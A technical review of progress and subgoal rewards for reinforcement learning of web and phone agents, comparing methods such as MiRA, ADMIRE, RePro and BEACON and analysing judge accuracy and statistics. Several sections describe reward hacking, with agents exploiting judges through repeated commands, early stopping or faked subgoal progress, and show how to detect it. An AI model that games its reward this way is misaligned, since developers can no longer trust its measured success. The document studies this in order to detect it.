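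Programs can also penalise suspicious behaviour. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives the example of a judge that looks for repeated attempts to fix a problem. An agent could satisfy this judge by running the same test several times. The paper adds checks for patterns such as repeated commands and commands that do nothing. These checks give each step 0 or −1, so the agent can't earn anything by exploiting them. However, someone has to anticipate each pattern, and a rule against repetition may punish an agent for reloading a slow page. An agent can also avoid every penalty by ending early, which would be unhelpful in MiRA's case.

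Asking the judge several times mainly helps with random errors. Rahman and colleagues assessed 788 reasoning steps themselves and found that a single verification agreed with them on 76% of steps, while a majority vote over 16 verifications agreed on 89%. In ZeroGUI, Hu and colleagues describe a stricter rule that accepts a run only if every vote is positive. With three independent votes, this rule would cut a false-positive rate of 20% to 0.8%, but also a detection rate of 90% to 73%.

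Retraining the reward model on the agent's latest runs, as WebRL did with its outcome judge, addresses errors that become common during training, but only if the new labels come from a more reliable source. MiRA also keeps training its progress critic, but the labels come from the same judges as before, so the critic will learn their mistakes more thoroughly.

### Checks that never affect the reward

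A developer also needs a measure of success that the agent has no incentive to exploit. It could come from a program that reads the site's database, or from a panel of judges like the one in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The panel should decide whether the whole task succeeded without seeing the subgoals, or it may miss the same failures as the checklist. Having three judges assess 200 runs would cost about $8 at the roughly 1.3 cents per call that Yang and colleagues paid. The panel becomes less independent if the developer repeatedly uses its verdicts to choose prompts and settings.

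Fresh human labels are still necessary, because all the models may make the same mistake. If an exploit occurs in 5% of runs, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one example. If it occurs in 1%, the chance is only 39%. It is therefore worth also labelling runs that had high predicted progress but failed the independent check, although these can't be used to estimate the overall error rate. Labelling 50 random runs after each of MiRA's six phases would require 300 labels, as many as *UI-TARS-2* collected once. At three minutes per run, this would take about 15 hours.

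Another option is to fade out the progress reward. ADMIRE multiplies its milestone reward by a factor that shrinks with every training epoch. If MiRA halved its weight of 0.3 after each phase, the weight in the sixth phase would be about 0.009, and a run that failed with three of four subgoals complete would earn less than 0.01. Fading limits hacking of the subgoals but leaves the outcome judge as easy to exploit as before. It also reduces the help the agent gets on tasks it hasn't yet learned.

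The evidence for fading is weak so far. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* tested ADMIRE without fading, and performance didn't fall. On one benchmark, the success rate was slightly higher without it (62.0% instead of 61.1%). The paper's proposed explanation is that milestones updated during training remain useful throughout. A fixed list might benefit more from fading, but the paper didn't test this.

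### How hacking appears in the curves

The usual warning sign is that the training reward keeps rising while independently verified success stalls or falls. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent rewarded for behaviour that looked careful and well grounded. Around step 500, the reward was rising and the agent answered about 26.8% of new questions exactly right. By step 1,000, the reward had reached about 0.50, but accuracy had dropped to about 19.9%. The collapse happened again in a later run with twice the maximum output length, so the paper attributes it to the design of the reward.

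With MiRA's setup, a developer could plot four curves instead of two, which would help to locate the problem:

| Critic's score | Subgoals ticked | Runs accepted by the outcome judge | Verified successes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Flat | Flat | Flat | The agent is exploiting the critic |
| Rises | Rises | Flat | Flat | The agent is exploiting the subgoal judge, or completing more subgoals without finishing |
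| Rises | Rises | Rises | Flat | The agent is exploiting the outcome judge |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises | The agent is improving |

To plot the second curve, the developer also has to run the subgoal judge on a sample of failed runs. Otherwise, the curve only includes runs that the outcome judge accepted.

The second row is ambiguous because an agent can stall without hacking. It may have learned to create the project but not to invite anyone. Human labels can settle this by showing whether the judge's ticks become less precise during training. If they do, the agent is probably exploiting the judge. If not, it is more likely to be making real progress and getting stuck later.

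Small changes in verified success are hard to detect. With 165 tasks and a success rate of 40%, one evaluation has a standard error of nearly four percentage points. A stall is convincing only if it lasts for several evaluations or if the agent attempts each task several times. When verified success declines, the simplest response is to go back to the version of the agent where it was highest. The tasks used to choose that version should be separate from those in the final test.

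An average success rate can also hide hacking on individual tasks. MiRA's rose from about 31% to 43% over its six phases, but the agent could have learned to fake progress on a few tasks while improving on most. A developer can look for tasks with high predicted progress and no verified successes, then group the failed runs by how they end. If more and more of the awesome-llms failures end with three names typed but the invitation unsent, the developer needs to fix the judge's question before continuing training.

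## Keeping scores comparable across tasks

An agent trains on hundreds of tasks at once, and a progress score of 0.5 should mean roughly the same on each. It might not, because subgoals may be bigger on some tasks than on others, the judge may be stricter on some sites than on others, and the judge may give different answers to the same question.

This may not do any harm, since the agent can't choose its tasks and so can't neglect GitLab for the higher rewards on the forum. But a single model learns from all the tasks, and tasks with larger differences in reward influence it more. MiRA also uses the same shaping weight on every site, so the progress reward may be too weak to help on one site and strong enough to compete with the outcome reward on another.

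### Subgoals of unequal size

One WebArena task is to like every post by the user CameronKelsey in a forum for landscape photographs. MiRA divides this task into four subgoals, each counting for a quarter of the score: navigate to the subreddit, search for the user's posts, like the first one, and repeat this for all other visible posts.

Suppose there are nine posts, and a direct run takes one step to open the forum, two to find the posts, nine to like them and one to end the attempt. Opening the forum adds 0.25 to the interpolated label, while each like after the first adds 0.028. With the shaping weight of 0.3, the agent receives 0.075 for opening the forum and about 0.008 for each of those likes.

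Agents with the same score can also have very different amounts of work left. At 0.75, this agent has liked one post out of nine. On a GitLab task to display issues with labels related to questions, the subgoals are to open the repository, go to its issues, open the label menu and select the label, so an agent at 0.75 has one click left.

In their validation, Wang and colleagues found that success became more likely with every completed subgoal, but that is an average over many tasks. Subgoals may still differ in how much they raise the chance of success, and a score of 0.5 may not mean the same on a forum as on GitLab.

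A developer can give the subgoals different weights. The label is then $\sum_k w_k z_k$, where $z_k$ is 1 if subgoal $k$ is complete and 0 otherwise, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues give the three checks in their newsletter example weights of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. These are almost equal, so the example shows little about how much weighting helps. Their ablation compares partial credit with pass-or-fail scoring, not with equal weights.

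For the forum task, sensible weights might be 0.1 for opening the forum, 0.1 for finding the posts, and 0.8 divided equally among the nine likes. Choosing weights for a thousand tasks is harder. The number of steps each subgoal takes is easy to measure, but a slow subgoal isn't necessarily an important one. If the weights matched each segment's share of the steps in a run, interpolation would turn the label back into $t/T$, the share of the run that has passed. It would be better to base the weights on how much each subgoal raises the agent's chance of success, though estimating this takes many more runs.

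### A judge that is stricter on some sites

Hao and colleagues report their results on OGRBench, the collection of recorded runs, separately for each platform. The table shows results for one judge, Gemini 3 Flash, with one method, OS-Themis.

| Platform | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | 93.5% | 83.9% |
| Phones | 89.9% | 90.4% |
| Ubuntu | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| Windows | 85.5% | 83.2% |
| Websites | 82.5% | 81.8% |

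The judge's accuracy differs by 11 points between macOS and websites, but we can't tell from this where it is strict. It could be equally accurate on two sites while rejecting real successes on one and accepting failures on the other. The macOS figure is also inflated because most of those runs failed. macOS scores lower than phones and Ubuntu on F1, which ignores correct rejections.

Another judge in the same comparison shows uneven strictness more clearly. The open model Qwen3-VL-8B, shown only the last two screenshots, recognised 46% of successful runs across the whole benchmark. On macOS, its accuracy of 80.5% and F1 of 11.8% are consistent with recognising only one of 16 successful runs, with no false positives. At that rate, an agent trained on macOS tasks with this judge would almost never be rewarded for succeeding.

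The same model became lenient when it saw as many screenshots as would fit. Its macOS results are then consistent with recognising 15 of 16 successes but also accepting 21 of 61 failures. Strictness therefore depends on the combination of model, evidence and platform, so a developer has to measure the detection rate and the false-positive rate separately for each site. A judge's strictness may vary less on simple subgoals than on these whole runs, but if MiRA's outcome judge were stricter on some sites than on others, this would still affect which sites contribute labels at all.

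### Asking the same question again

A language-model judge can also give different judgements of the same material each time it is run. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had several models judge the same material three times and measured each model's consistency across runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3, well below the paper's target of 0.8. Qwen 3 gave the same judgement all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

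If a yes/no judge of subgoals were this unstable, and equally so on every question, each answer would differ from its usual one about 15% of the time. Answers about plain facts should be more stable than ratings of conversations. Jiang and Ferraro's judge, for example, rarely changed its scores. Stability also depends on what the judge is rating. In *Rating Roulette*'s tests on summaries, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 scored coherence consistently but fluency inconsistently. A judge of subgoals might likewise be stable on whether a project exists but unstable on whether an agent has "reviewed" a list.

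Even random flips in the judge's verdicts can make scores incomparable because, like other random errors, they shrink the measured differences in progress. If the judge flips 15% of its verdicts on one site and 2% on another, differences shrink to 0.7 and 0.96 of their true size, so the same progress earns the agent about a quarter less reward on the first site.

Majority voting reduces this. If each answer independently has a 15% chance of differing from the judge's usual one, a majority vote of three would differ 6% of the time, and a vote of five about 3%. Close cases need many more votes. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeatedly asked judges which of two responses was better, on 29 tasks in ten categories. On average, a majority vote needed 11 trials to have a 95% probability of matching the verdict of 50 trials. Asking 11 times at every step would raise the earlier estimate for a training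 run from 5,455 US dollars to about 60,000, so it makes more sense to repeat only the doubtful checks.

Averages over many items are much steadier than single answers. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini score 200 items per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which was narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones but about as large as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking. Averaging over similar steps should steady the progress critic's scores in the same way.

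A judge can give stable answers that are wrong, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports the agreement between three repeated scores separately from the agreement with human ratings. A developer can measure both for each site by repeating a few hundred checks that people have also labelled. If the judge's answers are stable but too strict in the shop, repeating each check more times won't help.

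### Comparing runs only with runs of the same task

Suppose four runs come from two tasks. On each task, one run completed less of the work and the other more, and the two pairs are equally good. The judge is strict on one task and lenient on the other. A trainer can normalise the scores by subtracting an average and dividing by the standard deviation, taken either over all four runs or within each task:

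| Run | Score | Normalised over all runs | Normalised within the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict task, weaker run | 0.25 | −1.41 | −1 |
| Strict task, better run | 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Lenient task, weaker run | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Lenient task, better run | 0.75 | +1.41 | +1 |

Pooling scores across tasks can rank runs on a leniently scored task above runs on a strictly scored one, so that a good run on the strict task gets no more credit than a weak run on the lenient task. Normalising scores within each task removes this difference in leniency.

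Pooling scores across tasks does harm mainly by adding noise to training. Training can't make every action in a given situation more likely, so a bonus added to every score in a task averages out over enough runs. Until then, the agent may become less likely to repeat good actions on a strictly scored task because all of that task's scores are low.

Hao and colleagues normalise step scores within a group of eight runs on the same task to avoid assuming that scores are distributed the same way on every task. Their main ablations vary other settings, so it is unclear how much this choice contributes to their results.

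MiRA gets part of the benefit by rewarding changes in the score, which cancels any constant leniency in the judge. However, leniency is rarely constant. In successful runs, scores start near 0 and end near 1 whichever judge is used, so a lenient judge mostly raises the score too early. The agent is then rewarded before it takes the steps that merit the reward, and subtracting one score from the next doesn't correct this.

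Rewarding changes in the score also leaves differences in slope, so the same progress can earn more on one task than on another. Suppose the judge wrongly ticks 10% of incomplete subgoals everywhere, but detects 90% of completed ones on GitLab and only 60% in the shop. If ticks aren't permanent, completing one of four subgoals then earns 0.06 on average on GitLab and about 0.04 in the shop. Dividing the rewards by the spread within each task would correct this, because both shrink by the same factor.

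However, dividing by the spread magnifies noise when all runs of a task score nearly alike. Runs that score 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 get the same normalised scores as runs that score 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75. The differences in the first group may come only from inconsistency in the judge's scoring, yet they influence training as much as the real differences in the second.

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) suggests that dividing by the group's standard deviation can seriously limit learning. The researchers trained a model on long synthetic mathematics problems, with rewards for reaching intermediate results. The success rate rose from 5.7% to 19.1% when they only subtracted the group's average, but only to 7.1% when they also divided by the standard deviation. Magnified noise is a plausible explanation, though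 they didn't test it separately.

Hao and colleagues do divide by the spread of scores, and their agents still improved. One reason may be that they measure the spread over all steps of all eight runs. Verified key steps score much higher than ordinary ones, so the spread stays large even if the runs are equally good overall.

A compromise is to set a minimum for the divisor. With a minimum of 0.1, the scores from 0.49 to 0.51 become −0.1 to +0.1, while those from 0.25 to 0.75 still become −1.41 to +1.41. The developer could base the minimum on how much the judge's scores vary when it scores the same run several times.

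Normalising scores within a task cannot fix the order if the judge ranks the runs wrongly. It also removes the overall level of the scores, so eight runs that all stall at the first subgoal get the same range of scores as eight that nearly succeed. The outcome reward has to supply the missing information about how well the runs did overall.

### Choosing a judge prompt by measured success

Fu and colleagues' progressive point matching includes a way to test how useful a score is. For each mathematics problem, Gemini 3 Flash turns a reference solution into a list of intermediate results, or points. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then checks which points an attempt has reached. The method divides long attempts into four segments and rewards each segment for the increase in the number of points reached.

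If the count measures progress well, an attempt that starts from a more complete solution should both score higher and succeed more often. Fu and colleagues argue that success should rise linearly with the score, and they choose the judge's prompt accordingly:

1. Take eight problems that are very hard for the model.
2. Give the model the first 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the reference solution and let it continue, eight times for each length.
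3. Record how often the continuations reach the correct answer.
4. Have the judge score the finished attempts, and average the scores for each length.
5. Prefer the prompt whose average scores best follow the success rates.

This takes 320 attempts and no human labels. Fu and colleagues suggest adding a few handpicked attempts in which a person has found where the reasoning goes wrong, and checking whether the score reflects the error.

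The chosen prompt requires the judge to assess every point independently and to copy a passage from the attempt as evidence before each verdict. It had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.856, compared with 0.768 for a plain prompt that only asks for a yes or no on each point. A developer could easily use this method for web tasks. For the last awesome-llms subgoal, the judge would have to copy the three usernames from the member list before answering yes.

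However, a rank correlation tests only the order, not whether the relationship is linear. Suppose a task has four subgoals left and the agent has a 50% chance of completing each one. Its chance of success is 6% at the start, then rises to 13%, 25%, 50% and 100% as it completes them. The rank correlation with the score is perfect, yet about half of the increase comes from the last subgoal. Fu and colleagues assume similarly independent chances in their own theory, so it is doubtful that success rises linearly on long tasks. Their plot of the judged score against the share of the solution provided is roughly linear, but it doesn't show how the score relates to the chance of success.

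Their training results are strongest on long problems. The table shows success rates on GSM-Infinite, which generates synthetic word problems, by the number of operations each problem requires.

| Reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Outcome only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Share of points reached, one score per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
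| Increase in points, by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On competition mathematics, training with points gave a higher success rate than outcome reward alone on HMMT 2025 (37.9% against 35.4%) but a lower one on AIME 2025 (53.5% against 56.0%). On problems the model almost never solved, training with points raised the success rate from 0.4% to 3.5%, while outcome reward left it unchanged. These results support rewarding intermediate points on long problems, but they don't show that the choice of prompt mattered, because none of the ablations used the plain judge prompt for training.

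The method also tries to give every successful solution the same score, whatever its route. A second list records which points depend on which others, and reaching a later point earns credit for the earlier ones it makes redundant. In the theory, reaching the final answer earns every point. But the published prompt for building this list instructs the model not to let a final answer replace specific derivations. A correct solution by an unusual route may therefore still lose points, much like a successful web agent that skipped one of MiRA's subgoals.

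To apply the test to web agents, a developer could replay the first part of a successful run and let the agent continue from there. With 20 tasks per site, five starting points per task and eight continuations from each, this takes 800 runs per site. Eight continuations are too few to assess a single task, because the standard error of the success rate can be as high as 18 percentage points. Pooling the 20 tasks reduces it to at most 4 points, which is small enough to detect whether a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 30% chance of success on GitLab and 60% in the shop.

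Such a gap could appear even if the judge is equally strict on both sites, because the subgoals may be unequal or the agent may be better at shopping than at managing projects. Human labels for the same runs would show whether the judge is stricter on one site. The success rates will also change as the agent learns, so weights or prompts chosen with an early version of the agent may need rechecking with a later one.

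## Finding out whether the extra reward helped

Accurate and comparable progress scores may still fail to make an agent succeed more often. To find out, a developer has to train a second agent on outcome reward alone, starting from the same model and using the same tasks, number of runs and training algorithm. Removing only the progress critic from the full method is the cleanest version of this comparison. Four precautions make the result easier to interpret:

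- **Equal resources.** Subgoal checks cost compute and bring in knowledge from a stronger model. The comparison agent should get something of equal cost, such as more runs or demonstrations by that model.
- **A placebo.** A third agent gets extra reward at randomly chosen steps. If it improves just as much, the subgoals aren't the cause.
- **Several seeds.** Two training runs with identical settings can end far apart, so each agent needs to be trained more than once.
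- **An independent check.** A program or a person with no role in training decides which test runs succeeded.

Most published comparisons meet only some of these conditions.

### MiRA on WebArena-Lite

Wang and colleagues compared MiRA with WebRL, which also trains in phases and creates new tasks from the agent's failures but rewards only the outcome. Both agents started from the same imitation-trained Gemma model.

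| Gemma, 12 billion parameters | Success rate | Tasks solved out of 165 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 6.4% | about 11 |
| After imitation training | 30.9% | 51 |
| Then WebRL | 35.1% | 58 |
| Then MiRA instead of WebRL | 43.0% | 71 |

Imitation training accounts for two-thirds of the paper's headline improvement, from 6.4% to 43.0%. Only the 13-task difference between the last two rows might be due to the progress reward.

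These tasks are unevenly spread across the sites. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Site | Tasks | WebRL | MiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 19 | 13 | 14 |
| GitLab | 30 | 13 | 17 |
| Shop administration | 35 | 14 | 19 |
| Shop | 45 | 9 | 13 |
| Map | 26 | 8 | 8 |

The task counts for the sites add up to 155 rather than 165, but the other ten tasks contributed at most one success to either total. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains on GitLab and in shop administration to procedures whose steps the agent has to follow in strict order. They don't explain why maps showed no gain. Map tasks may depend more on finding the right place than on completing a procedure, though with only 26 tasks a small real gain could easily be missed.

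WebRL's developers reported higher scores in 2024, 42.4% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 43.0% with the 9-billion-parameter GLM-4. MiRA's score is therefore no higher than what outcome reward had already achieved with a smaller model. When Wang and colleagues tested the released Llama agent, it solved 38.8% of the tasks, about six tasks fewer than its developers had reported. The set of map tasks may have changed, since several older agents in the comparison have map scores that are only possible with a total of 30 map tasks. Differences in evaluation can apparently shift a result by nearly half of the gain in question.

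The comparison on Gemma is still more informative than one between different base models. However, WebRL may have been less well tuned for Gemma than for the models its developers used. MiRA's critic also learned from runs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had checked, and WebRL had no such help. We don't know how much the agent would have gained from demonstrations produced with the same number of Gemini calls.

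### MiRA without its parts

Wang and colleagues tested MiRA's components by changing one at a time and averaging each result over three trials. These tests avoid the problem of tuning a rival method.

| Version | Success rate after six phases |
|---|---|
| Full MiRA | 43% |
| Only the one-step advantage estimate | just over 37% |
| No progress critic | about 35% |
| KL divergence as the training objective | about 33% |

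The best evidence that MiRA's progress reward helped is that removing the critic lowered the success rate by about eight points, to the level of WebRL. Changing the training objective lowered it slightly more, so the agent's performance also depends on the choice of objective. According to Wang and colleagues, the KL objective can only make recorded actions more likely, so it can't directly discourage bad ones. It's unclear whether the three trials were separately trained agents or repeated tests of one agent. Repeated tests wouldn't show how much the result depends on luck in training.

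Another result suggests the critic did more than make the agent more consistent. Wang and colleagues estimated the chance that at least one of several attempts at a task succeeds, and at the end of training, MiRA was still 7.5 points ahead of the version without subgoals when each had eight attempts. If the progress reward had only made success more reliable on tasks that both agents could sometimes do, eight attempts should have removed most of this gap.

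About two-thirds of the reduction in loops came without subgoals. The share of runs that got stuck midway fell from about 33% after imitation training to about 25% with WebRL, which doesn't use subgoals, and about 21% with MiRA, which does. Some of the runs that no longer got stuck ended with a wrong answer instead.

Wang and colleagues also plot which subgoals the agent completed at each step. Before reinforcement learning, most runs stalled around the first two subgoals. In the last phase, the agent completed one after another, which is what MiRA is meant to achieve. However, the plot only compares phases of MiRA, and an agent that improved through outcome reward alone might show a similar change.

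### Phone agents

*ProgRM* found smaller differences on its 150 test tasks. The agent solved 84 (56.0%) after imitation training alone. Further training raised this to 88 (58.7%) with a learned outcome reward, 89 (59.3%) with automatic progress labels, and 93 (62.0%) with labels from the benchmark's milestones.

All five extra successes with milestone labels were on tasks that involved bookmarking, sharing or rating an article. On the other two kinds of task, the success counts were the same as with outcome reward. The benchmark also gives points for milestones, so it can measure partial progress independently of the reward model. The average was 2.35 points with outcome reward and 2.39 with milestone labels, so agents trained with milestone labels hardly got further on the tasks they failed.

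This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of denser reward, because the outcome reward came from a model that wrongly accepted more than half of the failed runs. Part of the gain may have come from ProgRM judging final success more accurately. A third agent trained on the benchmark's true outcomes would have separated the two explanations. The gain with automatic labels, which is the relevant one for a developer without ready-made milestones, was a single task.

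Hao and colleagues used true outcomes from AndroidWorld's own checks when they compared several methods on 116 phone tasks. All the agents started from Qwen3-VL-8B, which solved 48.3% of the tasks before training. The models that judged the agents' steps had 9 or 27 billion parameters.

| Reward | Success rate, 9B judge | Success rate, 27B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (no judge) | 54.3% | 54.3% |
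| Outcome and ADMIRE | 56.9% | 57.8% |
| Outcome and OS-Themis | 58.6% | 60.3% |
| Outcome and StainFlow | 60.3% | 62.3% |

Agents trained with outcome reward solved 63 tasks, and those trained with the other methods solved between 66 and about 72. The methods ranked in the same order with both judges. OS-Themis and StainFlow also shortened the average run from about 21 steps to between 18 and 19, which suggests that their agents wasted fewer actions. The training tasks used the same templates as the test tasks, with different random details, so the results don't show whether the agents would do better on new kinds of task.

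The comparison may be unfair to ADMIRE because Hao and colleagues left out the credit that the original method gives to every step of a failed run. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, removing that credit lowered performance more than any other reward ablation. In that paper's test on AndroidWorld, full ADMIRE solved 51 tasks with a 7-billion-parameter agent, compared with 46 for outcome reward. With a 3-billion-parameter agent, it solved 36, compared with 31 for outcome reward.

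The paper also argues that ADMIRE is especially useful on hard tasks, where it succeeded 19.0% of the time, compared with 9.5% for outcome reward. These percentages fit four and two successes out of 21, so the evidence is very thin. The results with other algorithms are more persuasive, because ADMIRE beat outcome reward by 2.3 to 8.6 points in all six comparisons (three training algorithms on each of two further benchmarks).

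A test that needs less compute than training an agent would be to check whether successful runs receive higher step rewards than failed ones. In Hao and colleagues' results, this gap is only loosely related to the number of tasks solved, although they treat a large gap as a sign of a good reward. With the larger judge, OS-Themis's gap shrank from 0.14 to 0.09 while its agent solved two more tasks. One reduced version of StainFlow had a gap of 0.32 and solved 66 tasks, while another had a gap of 0.14 and solved 67.

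### How much could be chance

The next table compares the main differences with their standard errors, treating the two results in each row as independent.

| Comparison with outcome reward | Test tasks | Gain in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiRA | 165 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| ProgRM, automatic labels | 150 | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| ProgRM, milestone labels | 150 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| ADMIRE, original test, 7B agent | 116 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
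| ADMIRE, retested with 27B judge | 116 | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| OS-Themis, 27B judge | 116 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| StainFlow, 27B judge | 116 | 8.0 | 6.5 |

None of the gains reaches two standard errors, the usual threshold for treating a difference as more than chance. All seven are positive, which is encouraging, but they aren't independent. For example, the last three are measured against the same outcome-reward agent, so if that agent happened to do badly, all three gains are too large. Developers also tend to publish their best settings, and Wang and colleagues may have chosen MiRA's shaping weight using the test tasks.

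The table is somewhat too pessimistic, because both agents in each comparison attempted the same tasks, so the comparison should depend on the tasks that only one of them solved. If MiRA solved 20 tasks that WebRL failed and WebRL solved 7 that MiRA failed, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. If the numbers were 33 and 20, it would be about 10%. Wang and colleagues don't report this overlap, although doing so would take little extra work.

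*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* marks its results as statistically significant at the 5% level. The agent trained with ADMIRE solved five more tasks than the agent trained with outcome reward, and a single pass over the tasks can't show that a gain of this size is significant. Even if the ADMIRE agent solved every task the other agent did plus five more, an exact test would give a p-value of 6%. The claim must therefore be based on repeated tests or on the larger gain over the untrained model.

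If the two agents are tested on different tasks, a developer would need about 600 tasks per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of eight percentage points, and about 1,500 for a gain of five. Testing both agents on the same tasks reduces these numbers, and so does averaging several attempts at each task. But adding test tasks doesn't remove the random variation between training runs.

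Ma and colleagues measured that luck on WebShop, a simulated online shop. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter agent three times without RePro's progress reward, and its average success rate was 65.8%, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points between runs. With RePro, the average was 76.2% and the standard deviation was 1.2 points. If other agents vary as much as the one without RePro, a single training run per method can't establish any of the gains in the table. RePro may also make training more stable, but three runs are too few to be confident in either the average or the spread.

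### Milestones from the environment

BEACON, the method in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, reads milestones from the environment, which avoids errors in judging whether the agent reached them. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, a milestone might be picking up an object or heating it. In WebShop, it is a move to a page closer to the right product. ScienceWorld, a text game about experiments, provides its own subgoal signals.

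If a segment of a run ends with a milestone at step $t_k$, an action at step $t$ within it earns

$$r_t = R\,\gamma^{\,t_k - t},$$

where $R$ is the reward for a milestone and $\gamma$ is 0.95. Actions after the last milestone earn nothing. The trainer compares each reward with the average reward per step among runs that reached the same milestone, and adds the result to GRPO's usual advantage.

The results below are for agents with 1.5 billion parameters. GiGPO uses only outcome reward, but also compares actions that different runs took in the same state.

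| Benchmark | GRPO | GiGPO | BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 72.8% | 86.1% | 91.4% |
| WebShop | 56.8% | 65.0% | 75.6% |
| ScienceWorld | 21.1% | 25.8% | 45.3% |

These gains are much larger than those of the judge-based methods on phones, but their size depends on the baseline. On ALFWorld, BEACON beat GRPO by nearly 19 points, but GiGPO, which uses no milestones, beat GRPO by 13. On ScienceWorld, BEACON beat GRPO by 24 points and GiGPO beat it by only 5.

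BEACON's ablations include a placebo test, which most other studies lack. When the trainer treated five random steps as milestones, the success rate on ALFWorld was 74.2%, barely above GRPO. The choice of milestones therefore matters, not just the extra reward. When the trainer ignored half of the real milestones, the rate was 82.8%, so the agent kept about half of the gain. This suggests that a judge can miss many completions and still be useful. A fallible judge would also report false completions, and these tests don't cover missed and false completions together.

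One ablation removed the comparison of final outcomes, leaving only the milestone rewards. Success on ALFWorld dropped sharply to 23.4%, apparently because agents learned to reach milestones in ways that led to failure later. Success on WebShop was 67.9%, well above GRPO. Milestone rewards alone can work well where reaching milestones naturally leads to success, but a developer can't assume this will be true of a new set of tasks.

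### An agent that scores itself

In RePro, the agent scores its own steps in hindsight. The trainer multiplies each increase in these scores by 0.1 and adds it to the environment's reward. It also rewards correct formatting and agreement between the hindsight scores and the estimates the agent made during the run. However, the agent first imitates successful runs that an outside model, DeepSeek-V4, has scored.

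Part of RePro's improvement comes from this warm-up. Ma and colleagues therefore trained another agent with the same warm-up but no progress reward. The table shows success rates on 256 WebShop tasks.

| Agent size | Prompted to estimate progress, no warm-up | Warm-up, no progress reward | RePro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 73.4% | 75.0% | 81.6% |
| 3B | 71.9% | 78.9% | 83.6% |
| 7B | 78.9% | 79.7% | 84.4% |

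The 3B agent's gain drops from nearly 12 points to under 5 when measured against the second column, which is the fairer baseline. RePro leads that baseline by 4.7 to 6.6 points across the three sizes. Each figure comes from the checkpoint that did best in evaluation, so all of them are somewhat inflated.

Ma and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent's progress estimate instead of the increase in that estimate. For the 1.5B agent on ALFWorld, this lowered the best success rate from 87.5% to 74.2%, while RePro, which rewards the increase, reached 99.2%. In several other settings, rewarding the estimate did no harm or helped slightly. These results are some evidence for rewarding changes in progress, although RePro also differs from the simpler version in other ways.

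RePro's estimates separated successful runs from failed ones far better than the baseline's did. For the 3B agent, the gap was 31.6 percentage points with RePro and 1.1 with the baseline. But RePro's agent already knew the outcome when it made these estimates, and the baseline's agent didn't, so the larger gap doesn't show that RePro's agent is better at recognising progress during a run.

### When the agent never reaches the first subgoal

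Wang and colleagues warn that training favours runs that master the early stages of a task, because an agent that never reaches the first subgoal gets no subgoal reward. Suppose the first subgoal is to open GitLab's new-project page, and the agent has a 2% chance of doing so on each attempt. It then has only a 15% chance of opening the page at least once in eight attempts. The other three subgoals make no difference until it does.

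MiRA's critic may ease this limitation a little. Its interpolated labels rise before the agent completes the first subgoal, so a critic trained on similar GitLab tasks might reward the agent for opening the right menu. But a task without any successful runs contributes no labels, and the critic has little relevant training data if the site or the kind of task is unfamiliar.

Imitation training was largely responsible for getting agents started. Untrained Gemma failed to make a reasonable attempt in about 32% of runs, and MiRA's reinforcement learning began only after Gemma had learned from demonstrations. RePro's training became unstable for the 1.5B and 3B agents without the imitation warm-up.

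How early the first subgoal comes also matters. BEACON's 1.5B agent solved 0.7% of ScienceWorld tasks with prompting alone and 45.3% after training. Early milestones that an agent can reach by trial and error probably made this possible. On ALFWorld, between 39% and 47% of GRPO's training runs completed at least one milestone and then failed, so there was plenty of partial progress to reward. For awesome-llms, a developer could add an earlier subgoal, such as opening the menu for new items, if agents never reach the form.

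### The benchmarks in late 2026

ALFWorld leaves almost no room to measure improvement. RePro's 7B agent solved all 256 test tasks at its best checkpoint. Averaged over later checkpoints, it solved 97.5%, while an agent that only received a penalty for badly formatted progress estimates solved 97.8%.

On AndroidWorld, better base models have mattered more than better rewards. ADMIRE raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 32.8% to 44.0%, but the newer Qwen3-VL-8B scored 48.3% before Hao and colleagues trained it. UI-TARS-2 had already reached 73.3% in 2025, well above StainFlow's 62.3%.

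A small open model trained with MiRA scored 43.0% on WebArena-Lite, higher than GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and the Gemini 2.5 models in the same comparison. Those proprietary models are several generations old by late 2026, so the result shows that MiRA helped a small open model but doesn't show what web agents can now do. None of these experiments tested whether subgoal rewards still help an agent based on a current frontier model.

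A stronger agent succeeds more often, so outcome reward is less sparse and subgoals help less on the same tasks. Subgoals may still help on longer tasks. With 7-billion-parameter agents on ALFWorld, BEACON's lead over GiGPO was 1.5 points on short tasks and 10.8 on long ones. But "long" here only means a best solution of more than seven steps, so it is uncertain whether the lead would keep growing on tasks that need dozens of steps.
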